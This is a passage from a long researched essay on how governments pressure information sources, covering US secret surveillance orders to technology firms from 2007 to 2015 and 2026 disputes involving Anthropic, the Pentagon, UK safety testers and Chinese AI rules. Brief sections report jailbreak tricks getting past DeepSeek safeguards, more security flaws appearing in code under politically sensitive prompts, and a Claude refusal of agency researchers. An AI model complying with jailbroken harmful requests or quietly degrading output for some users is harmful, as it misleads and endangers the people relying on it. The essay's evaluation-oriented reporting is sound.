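A fire in November 2025 tested what this smaller press could achieve. It killed more than 150 people in a group of apartment towers under renovation. Reporters soon established that residents had complained about the flammable materials on the scaffolding. Police arrested people connected with the renovation, and the chief executive appointed a judge to lead an inquiry. But national security police arrested a student who had petitioned for an independent investigation, and Beijing's security office in the city summoned foreign journalists to warn them about their coverage.

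## American technology companies under secret orders, 2007–2015

The Hong Kong government closed *Apple Daily* openly. In the United States, newspapers stayed free and elections competitive, but the government compelled communications companies to hand over customers' data and forbade them to disclose this. One company challenged an order before independent judges, but the public did not learn its name for years.

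### What a gagged company could say

The FBI can demand records from a company by sending it a national security letter, without asking a judge. A letter can cover a customer's identity, bills and contacts but not the contents of messages, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). To get contents, the government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). For surveillance inside the country, it usually needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. To monitor foreigners abroad, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence can themselves issue directives to companies.

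A national security letter comes with a gag order if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security or somebody's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomacy. The company can still tell its lawyers and the employees it needs to carry out the demand, and it can ask a court to lift the gag. FISA orders impose a similar duty of secrecy. Until 2014 the government also classified the number of demands each company received. A spokesperson could say that the company obeyed the law, or criticise surveillance in general, but could not disclose that number.

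The secrecy also hid the FBI's mistakes. Congress told the Justice Department's inspector general to examine the letters, and his reports of 2007 to 2010 found that agents had issued some without proper authority and misstated facts in others, according to *What is a warrant canary?*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The inspector general could find the pattern because he had access to the FBI's files, whereas each company saw only its own letters.

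### Yahoo's secret case

In 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government order companies to help it monitor people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated its customers' constitutional right against unreasonable searches. In November the government asked the surveillance court to force Yahoo to comply.

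The government argued that Yahoo had no standing to defend its customers' rights, but Yahoo won this point. The customers could not defend their rights themselves because nobody had told them about the surveillance. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), written by the lawyers who represented Yahoo, says that if the company had lost on standing, nobody could have challenged such an order until prosecutors used the results in a criminal trial.

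Yahoo lost on everything else. The court ruled against it on 25 April 2008. Its lawyers first read the decision four days later, without permission to take notes, and received a copy on 5 May, when the government demanded an answer the same day. Yahoo appealed instead. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week until Yahoo complied. After *n* weeks the total, in millions of dollars, would have been

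1.75 × (2ⁿ − 1).

That would have come to about $26 million after four weeks, $446 million after eight and $7.2 billion after twelve. The last figure is roughly Yahoo's revenue for 2008. The court refused to suspend its order during the appeal, and Yahoo filed a report on its compliance on 14 May, according to the chronology in *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*. A review court upheld the directives in August.

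Yahoo had to argue against evidence it could not see. The government gave the judges a longer classified file than the one it shared with Yahoo. The additional material included an earlier decision on the procedures in dispute. The government also assured the review court that it kept no database of incidentally collected information about Americans, a claim Yahoo could not test.

In January 2009 the review court published its ruling with Yahoo's name blacked out. The Intercept (2014), citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the government used the decision to press other companies into complying. Customers could not reward Yahoo for resisting or ask its competitors why they had not. Officials had told Yahoo's lawyers to expect to wait 25 years before discussing the case. They waited six, because a leak in June 2013 gave Yahoo grounds to ask for publication. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance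 Court of Review (2014) unsealed the declassified record on 11 September 2014. Yahoo's general counsel, quoted in Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014), said parts of it remained secret even from the company's own team.

### Snowden and the newspapers

Some members of Congress also knew things they could not disclose. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could not correct Clapper publicly.

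The facts got out through Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked for the NSA in Hawaii:

1. Snowden copied a large number of classified files and contacted Glenn Greenwald, an American journalist living in Brazil, and Laura Poitras, an American film-maker living in Berlin.
2. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and met them there in early June, together with a reporter from *The Guardian*, a British newspaper.
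3. On 5 June *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over records of its customers' calls every day. The next day it and *The Washington Post* described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from nine internet companies, including Yahoo and Google.
4. Snowden let *The Guardian* name him on 9 June. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act, and he left for Moscow, where Russia gave him asylum.
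5. Newspapers in other countries, such as *Der Spiegel* in Germany and *O Globo* in Brazil, published stories about American surveillance of their own governments and citizens.

Several of the companies replied that they had never given the NSA direct access to their servers. That may have been true, but the companies could not lawfully describe the orders they obeyed, so readers had no good way to judge the denials.

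British officials tried to stop *The Guardian* from reporting on the Snowden files. The cabinet secretary, Jeremy Heywood, told its editor, Alan Rusbridger, "We can do this nicely or we can go to law", according to Poynter's *Watch The Guardian destroy hard drives with Snowden files* (2014). British judges can order a newspaper not to publish. American courts have very rarely allowed this since 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In DW's *Muzzling the press*, Rusbridger says he told officials that there were other copies in America and Brazil. Once they threatened to go to court, he chose to destroy the London copy rather than hand it over or let a judge freeze the reporting.

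On 20 July 2013, three Guardian staff members destroyed the computers with angle grinders and drills in the newspaper's basement while technicians from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, watched. The paper kept reporting on the files, mostly from New York. "We just won't do it in London," Rusbridger wrote, as quoted in Information Age's *UK govt demanded destruction of The Guardian hard drives*.

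In Besley and Prat's model of media bribery, a government must silence every outlet that holds the story. The British government had power over only one set of disks, and it knew before they were destroyed that other sets existed. Publishing in several countries also let the reporters choose the legal system that protected them best. South African editors took the same precaution in 2017 when they sent a copy of the Gupta emails abroad.

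Distributing the files did much less to protect the people carrying them. On 18 August 2013, police at Heathrow airport held David Miranda, Greenwald's partner, for nine hours under an anti-terrorism law. In 2016 an appeal court ruled that the detention was lawful but that the law gave journalists too little protection. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and would face trial if he returned to the United States.

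### Lavabit's encryption keys

Lavabit, a small American email service that advertised its privacy, had more than 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013 a judge ordered it to let the FBI record in real time whom one user was writing to and when. The user's name was secret, but court papers released in 2016 accidentally revealed that the account was Snowden's. This was an ordinary criminal investigation, so the order came from a regular federal court, which sealed the case.

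Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, objected because the information was encrypted and the service used only five pairs of keys for all its customers, so anyone with the private keys could read everybody's traffic. On 13 July he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000. According to the Fourth Circuit's *In re: Under Seal* (2014), the government refused, partly because it could not have checked what he provided. A judge ordered him to surrender the keys by 2 August. He handed over eleven pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison gave the FBI usable keys and shut the service down.

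Levison wrote on Lavabit's website that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people", but he could not explain what had happened. Closing the service was the strongest signal he could lawfully send, and it ended his business. Yahoo, with hundreds of millions of users and a duty to its shareholders, could hardly have done the same. Levison's appeal failed because he had not raised his main legal arguments before the first judge. Just Security pointed out that the appeal court therefore never decided whether the surveillance law he challenged allows the government to demand encryption keys.

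### What changed, and what did not

Google asked the surveillance court for permission to publish figures on FISA orders in June 2013, and Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn made similar requests. That summer the government let companies publish one total for all demands, in bands of 1,000, but this mixed secret orders with ordinary police requests. On 27 January 2014 it offered better terms and the companies dropped their cases. Under the letter attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Misc. 13-03 Notice* (2014), a company could choose between:

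- separate figures for national security letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders, in bands of 1,000; or
- a single total for all of them, in bands of 250.

Every set of reporting bands began at zero. The first option delayed FISA figures by six months, or by two years for the first order on a new product. *Clapper and Holder Remind Us Disclosure Mostly Pertains to Targets* (emptywheel, 2014) points out that companies would mostly count the accounts the government had targeted, so the reports would leave out other people whose messages it also collected.

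Clapper and the attorney general, Eric Holder, said the government had been right to classify the figures, but the public interest in releasing them now outweighed the risk. Companies had already wanted to publish more before the leak. After it, their customers were demanding answers, and the government could no longer hide the programme's existence by keeping the numbers secret.

Companies could also change their products without discussing any order. In October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, and both companies encrypted those links. In September 2014 Apple released iPhone software with encryption that it said it could not unlock. Encrypting the links stops an agency from reading data it taps from a cable, but the company still holds the data and can be ordered to hand it over.

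The clearest political change was a limit on searches of phone records. From February 2014 analysts could follow contacts only two steps from a suspect's number instead of three, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. If every phone contacts 100 others, two steps reach 10,000 numbers and three reach a million. An official privacy board had reported in January 2014 that it could not find any case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the country. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

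On 2 June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the government's bulk collection of phone records and left the records with the phone companies. The Act also lets outside lawyers argue before the surveillance court in important new cases. The judges in Yahoo's case had no such help. The government must now publish significant rulings where possible, and companies can report the number of orders they receive in narrower bands, including an annual total in bands of 100.

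In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the agreement under which thousands of American companies moved Europeans' personal data to the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had brought the case after reading about PRISM. The ruling imposed commercial costs on the companies, but the intelligence agencies kept PRISM.

Section 702 of FISA, PRISM's legal basis, came from a 2008 law that replaced the one Yahoo had fought. Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in 2024, when it also widened the range of companies that must help. The government's count of foreign targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to nearly 270,000 in 2023. Section 702 was easier to defend than the phone-records programme, because the same privacy board judged it useful against terrorism and because its targets are foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. In 2016 Britain's parliament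 passed a law that largely kept its intelligence agencies' bulk surveillance powers, but put them on a clearer legal basis and under stronger oversight.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies tried to warn customers about secret orders by using warrant canaries. A warrant canary is a regularly published statement that a company has received no such orders, which it removes when one arrives. Apple, for example, stated in 2013 that it had never received an order under the law behind the phone-records programme.

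Warrant canaries rest on the legal theory that a government may be able to force a company to keep quiet but cannot force it to lie, because American courts have rarely upheld compelled speech and, as far as EFF knew, had never upheld compelled false speech. EFF admitted that no court had ruled on a canary. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016) argued that a judge could easily treat removing a canary as revealing the order and so breaching the gag. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that removing a canary is not legal in every country.

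Even a lawful warrant canary reveals little. Pinterest reported "National security: 0" from July 2013, then switched in 2015 to a band of 0–249. The change strongly suggests that it received at least one demand, but doesn't show what kind or how many. EFF and its partners ran a project to monitor canaries, and the number they tracked grew from eleven to almost seventy in a year. They found that companies often forgot to update their canaries, moved them to another page, or took them down and later restored them unchanged.

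Suppose 100 companies publish canaries, and during the year five receive a secret order and remove theirs. Ten more canaries disappear because of neglect or a website redesign. Only one in three of the disappearances that customers see would then reflect a real order. A canary also works only once, because a company that has removed it can't use it to signal a second order, and large companies that receive orders all the time can't use one at all.

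### The argument over harm

Security officials said Snowden had helped the country's enemies. In October 2013 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said revealing the reach and limits of GCHQ's techniques caused enormous damage and gave terrorists an advantage. Many of the files also described spying on foreign powers, which had little to do with Americans' rights. Journalists replied that they had withheld most of the material and consulted officials before publishing. The agencies kept most of their evidence of harm secret, so outsiders could not assess it. They had also exaggerated the value of their surveillance before. The NSA's director had credited its surveillance programmes with helping to disrupt 54 plots, but conceded to senators that the phone records had been crucial in only one or two cases.

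Twitter went to court over a much more limited disclosure. In April 2014 the company sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to give exact numbers, including any zeros, or at least narrower ranges such as 1 to 99. The FBI refused, but said Twitter could tell users that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them were affected. Users could not check that claim without the figures the FBI would not let Twitter publish.

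Twitter sued that October. The trial judge at first found the government's evidence insufficient and told the government to proceed with security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers. One lawyer passed his background check, but the FBI still refused to show him the secret evidence, saying he had no need to know it. The judge then read a more detailed secret statement and changed her mind.

In March 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision. Jay Tabb, an FBI official, had argued that adversaries could use exact figures to judge whether Twitter was a safe way to communicate, and changes over time to see where the government was directing its attention. He added that if Twitter won, other companies would publish similar figures and an adversary could compare them. The argument is serious, because a terrorist choosing between two services would want to know which one had received no orders.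 It is weaker for figures that were almost ten years old when the appeal court ruled, though the trial judge had accepted that even old totals could do harm.

EFF called the ruling a new low in judges' deference to national security claims. The appeals judges wrote that their analysis relied mainly on classified material, which Twitter had no chance to answer. One of the three, however, would have found the government's public evidence sufficient. In January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the redactions in place.

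## AI developers under American and Chinese state pressure, 2025–2026

In 2026 the American government pressed AI developers over what the military could do with their models and which foreigners could use or test them. One company resisted in open court, so the public could read its emails with officials within months. Twitter, by contrast, fought for years to publish a few numbers about secret government demands. Chinese developers also face government pressure. Some of it is in published law, but foreign reporters have to piece together the rest from unnamed sources.

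### The Pentagon's terms

American military and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military was doing with its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

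In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth believed that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

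In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive replied that some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary.

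Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the military's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. That law, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February and pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

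At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Officials acted on these posts at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Hegseth did not sign the formal designation until 3 March.

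The ban pressured Anthropic through its customers, much as Orbán's government pressured critical media through advertisers, but the sums were much larger for Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### What the lawsuits brought out

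Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Its author, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the wording of a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Government lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and accepted that Claude was no riskier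 than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic's case was open enough for Parloff to report the July hearing in California as it happened (*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026), whereas Yahoo's was secret.

The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law he relied on, which is aimed at an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these wider penalties.

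The D.C. Circuit sided with the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interfering with the military "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", and the majority decided that this person need not be hostile. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure because it thought the failure had made no difference. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law, too, required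 malicious intent.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority was persuaded by evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. People could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. But the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Lin also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any penalty, that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

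The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The timing partly supports this, because he made his threat two days before Amodei published the refusal and tied the threat to the "all lawful uses" clause. But Amodei had already written and spoken publicly about military AI in January and February, and Michael's memo lists the press coverage among the reasons for the designation. The wider ban is especially hard to explain as a safety measure. A company that supplies meals to an army base would have had to stop using Claude for its accounts, a use that could not endanger anyone in battle. Lin ruled on that ban, whereas the D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

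On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, saying that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

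On 18 November the government opposed the rehearing request, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's permanent injunction applies to the actions she struck down, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the other law (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

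### Who made the dispute public

By February, newspapers had outlined both sides' positions, citing "people familiar with the matter". Michael and Amodei complained in their emails about the "noise" this caused. Amodei then put the refusal on the record himself, and the court case made the documents public.

Employees played a smaller part. In March a group of OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although OpenAI had just announced its own deal with the Pentagon. No union took a leading role, and the employees who filed the brief had no power to stop work on military contracts.

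A leak from inside Anthropic had more mixed results. On 4 March *The Information*, a technology news site, published a post in which Amodei told staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". Anthropic then published an apology in which he said that the company had not leaked the post or asked anyone else to. Readers learned what Amodei thought in private, but government lawyers used the article against Anthropic in court, even though Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the article appeared.

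Most of this information is public because Anthropic refused in public and could afford two lawsuits. A developer that accepts the Pentagon's clause has nothing to sue about, so no judge will order the release of its emails. The dispute also gave other companies a reason to keep disagreements private, because Michael had treated publicity as evidence of a security risk.

Anthropic also had a product the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. This interest is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with. A smaller company with a replaceable product could not have counted on such interest.

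### A block on foreign users

In 2026, the American government also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard that September. A second Bloomberg report, NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, repeated this in October. Neither report gives the legal power the government used, the date of the block or how it ended.

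Export-control law is one possible basis for the restriction. It can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Bloomberg's phrase "any foreign national" would fit such a rule, but it is too brief to prove that officials used one. Whether officials used a formal order matters because a company can challenge one in court but has little to challenge if the request was informal. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the restriction was proportionate without knowing which models it covered and what danger officials had in mind.

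Foreign access evidently still depended partly on officials in September. When Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos 5.1, it said only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use it. It said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to more U.S. and foreign partners.

### British testers and the White House request

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. UK AISI is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Developers give it access voluntarily, so the White House could interrupt its work without relying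 on any law.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partner countries. This concern is reasonable because some recent models can break into computer systems, and an agency that sees a model first has time to repair the weaknesses it finds. The official also said the reason was that "they're American companies", and that the White House had applied this policy to every new frontier model.

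According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. UK AISI can test a model like any other customer once it is on sale, but that is too late to warn the developer before release. UK AISI also depends on the developer for versions with the safeguards switched off, which can reveal what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

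UK AISI had already lacked access to Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. Mint, relaying Politico's report, says Anthropic appeared to be following the White House request. But UK AISI said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so Anthropic may have been following a broader restriction or limiting the release for its own reasons. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. De Zoete's letter also said that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the institute had not lost all pre-release access. Astra's testing would also fit the White House's account of a review that delays British testing without preventing it, if American officials had examined the model first.

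The restriction did not last. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* says ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

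The reversal came 17 days after Politico's story, but this doesn't establish that publicity caused it. *The Telegraph* credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Britain might have got the same result privately. The press did let members of parliament and other outsiders know that the tests were at risk while the government could still act.

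Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI is in a similar position to foreign reporters who need visas to work in Hong Kong. It can work freely once it has access, but another government can interfere with that access without accusing it of anything.

### Rules and instructions in China

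China's main rules on AI content are public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing material that incites people to subvert the state. The rules also cover discrimination, privacy and false information. The government says they are meant to protect national security and the public interest and to help the industry develop.

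Chinese technical guidance from 2024 gives developers a way to test compliance. They must prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and it should refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They must also prepare at least 500 questions that it should answer, and it should refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The second set is meant to stop developers from making a model refuse anything that mentions politics. A company that offers its model to the public must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, so the rules work partly like a licence.

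Outsiders can read these rules but cannot see every instruction officials give. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services and to keep secret what they learn about that work. An employee who told a reporter about a request for help could face prosecution. American companies face similar gag orders, but Yahoo and Twitter could challenge theirs before judges independent of the government. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, as does its only legal trade union federation.

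*The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, without formally banning it. Officials reportedly feared that executives might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might have them detained as a bargaining chip. The precedent they had in mind was Canada's arrest in 2018, at America's request, of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a prominent Chinese AI developer, had to leave their passports with its parent company.

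These reports are plausible, but outsiders can check little of them. Reporters can see, for example, that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not attend the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He seldom appears in public, so his absence is weak evidence of an instruction from the state. A company might also impose a passport rule itself because it fears losing staff and secrets to competitors.

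The *Financial Times* reported another kind of pressure in August 2025. Its sources said Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but technical problems forced the company to return to Nvidia's chips and delayed the model. The government's motive was understandable, because American export controls had cut Chinese developers off from Nvidia's best products. Outsiders could see that the model was late but needed insiders to explain why.

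Foreign newspapers have fewer people in China to follow up such reports than they once did. In 2020 the government expelled more than a dozen journalists from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, after the United States restricted the staff of Chinese state media. As in Hong Kong, the foreign journalists who remain need official permission to work, and their sources face more risk than they do.

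### What downloaded models reveal

Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone with powerful enough computers can download the weights, run the model privately and test it without asking the developer or the Chinese government. Anthropic does not publish its weights, so British testers needed its cooperation to examine Mythos 5.1.

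Weights also help to locate censorship. A tester can proceed like this:

1. Put politically sensitive questions to the developer's own app.
2. Download the weights and put the same questions to the model on a private computer.
3. Look for questions that only the app refuses, which suggests a filter added to the app.
4. Look for questions that the downloaded model also refuses or answers with official slogans, which suggests that its training is responsible.
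5. Repeat the questions in other languages and with models from other countries.

Reporters at *WIRED* used much the same approach in January 2025 to examine DeepSeek's newly released model, R1, and found both kinds of censorship. A month later Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. This would have been much harder if the model had existed only on DeepSeek's servers.

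The American government has also used downloaded weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison. When harmful requests used a common trick for getting past safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

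CAISI has an interest in such results. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 instructed the Commerce Department to look for party propaganda in Chinese models and to promote American AI abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also chose the questions and decided which narratives were false. These choices could exaggerate the difference between the two countries' models, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, because *WIRED* and others who were not under the same instructions found censorship in the same Chinese models. Sceptics in any country can also download the weights and try different questions.

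CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was less one-sided. CAISI found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had reason to leave out the results in the other languages. The finding also suggests that a foreign evaluator who tests only in English may miss much of the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

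Private companies have looked for less obvious effects. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, asked DeepSeek's R1 to write code and checked the code for serious security flaws. Flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the code when the requests contained no politically sensitive words, and in 27.2 per cent when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike sells protection against such flaws, so it benefits from public concern about them. It suggested that the flaws might be an accidental result of training the model to follow the party line, and did not claim that DeepSeek had planted them.

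Even a careful test cannot establish whether an official demanded the behaviour it finds. A model might avoid discussing the Tiananmen massacre because an official demanded it, because the developer interpreted the published rules cautiously, or because the model learned from websites that the state had already censored. The model's weights do not record officials' demands. Thousands of test questions could also miss a hidden behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers.

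The developer decides which weights to publish and may keep its most powerful model private. But once people around the world have downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the government can recall it. The Snowden files similarly survived the destruction of the London copy.

### Proposals for government control of AI laboratories

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have left Anthropic in private hands but forced it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Other Americans have proposed or predicted much greater government control. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would be running a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies could not protect such powerful technology from foreign spies. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended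 developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), because China might respond with sabotage or a faster programme of its own. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worried more about power at home. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they thought merging the leading American projects would probably do more harm than good, largely because a few people would control the technology with no competitors to restrain them.

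A government can also gain influence over a company without taking it over. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The stake was far too small to outvote the other shareholders, but it gave the state a seat on the subsidiary's board.

A government-run AI laboratory would lack several of the channels that exposed the Anthropic dispute. Its managers could not sue the government over a demand and would have no commercial reason to publish their objections. Employees would need security clearances and could face prosecution for talking to reporters, as Snowden did. Foreign testers would probably have even less access, and officials worried about foreign spies would be unlikely to publish the model's weights. But congressional committees and inspectors general would have a clearer right to examine a public project than a private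 company. The inspector general who exposed the FBI's misuse of national security letters had that kind of access, but the public could read only the findings that the government agreed to declassify.

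## Comparison of the cases, with cross-country evidence

Some outside source of information survived in every case, from the occupied Netherlands to China's AI industry, but only some of these sources changed what those in power did.

| Case | What survived, and for how long | What it revealed | Who could impose a sanction | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Norway, 1940–45 | Illegal papers and the BBC, throughout | War news, arrests | Strikers, briefly | Repression grew harsher |
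| Denmark, 1940–43 | Unions under their own leaders; illegal papers, mostly from 1943 | War news | Strikers | Germany lost a cooperative government |
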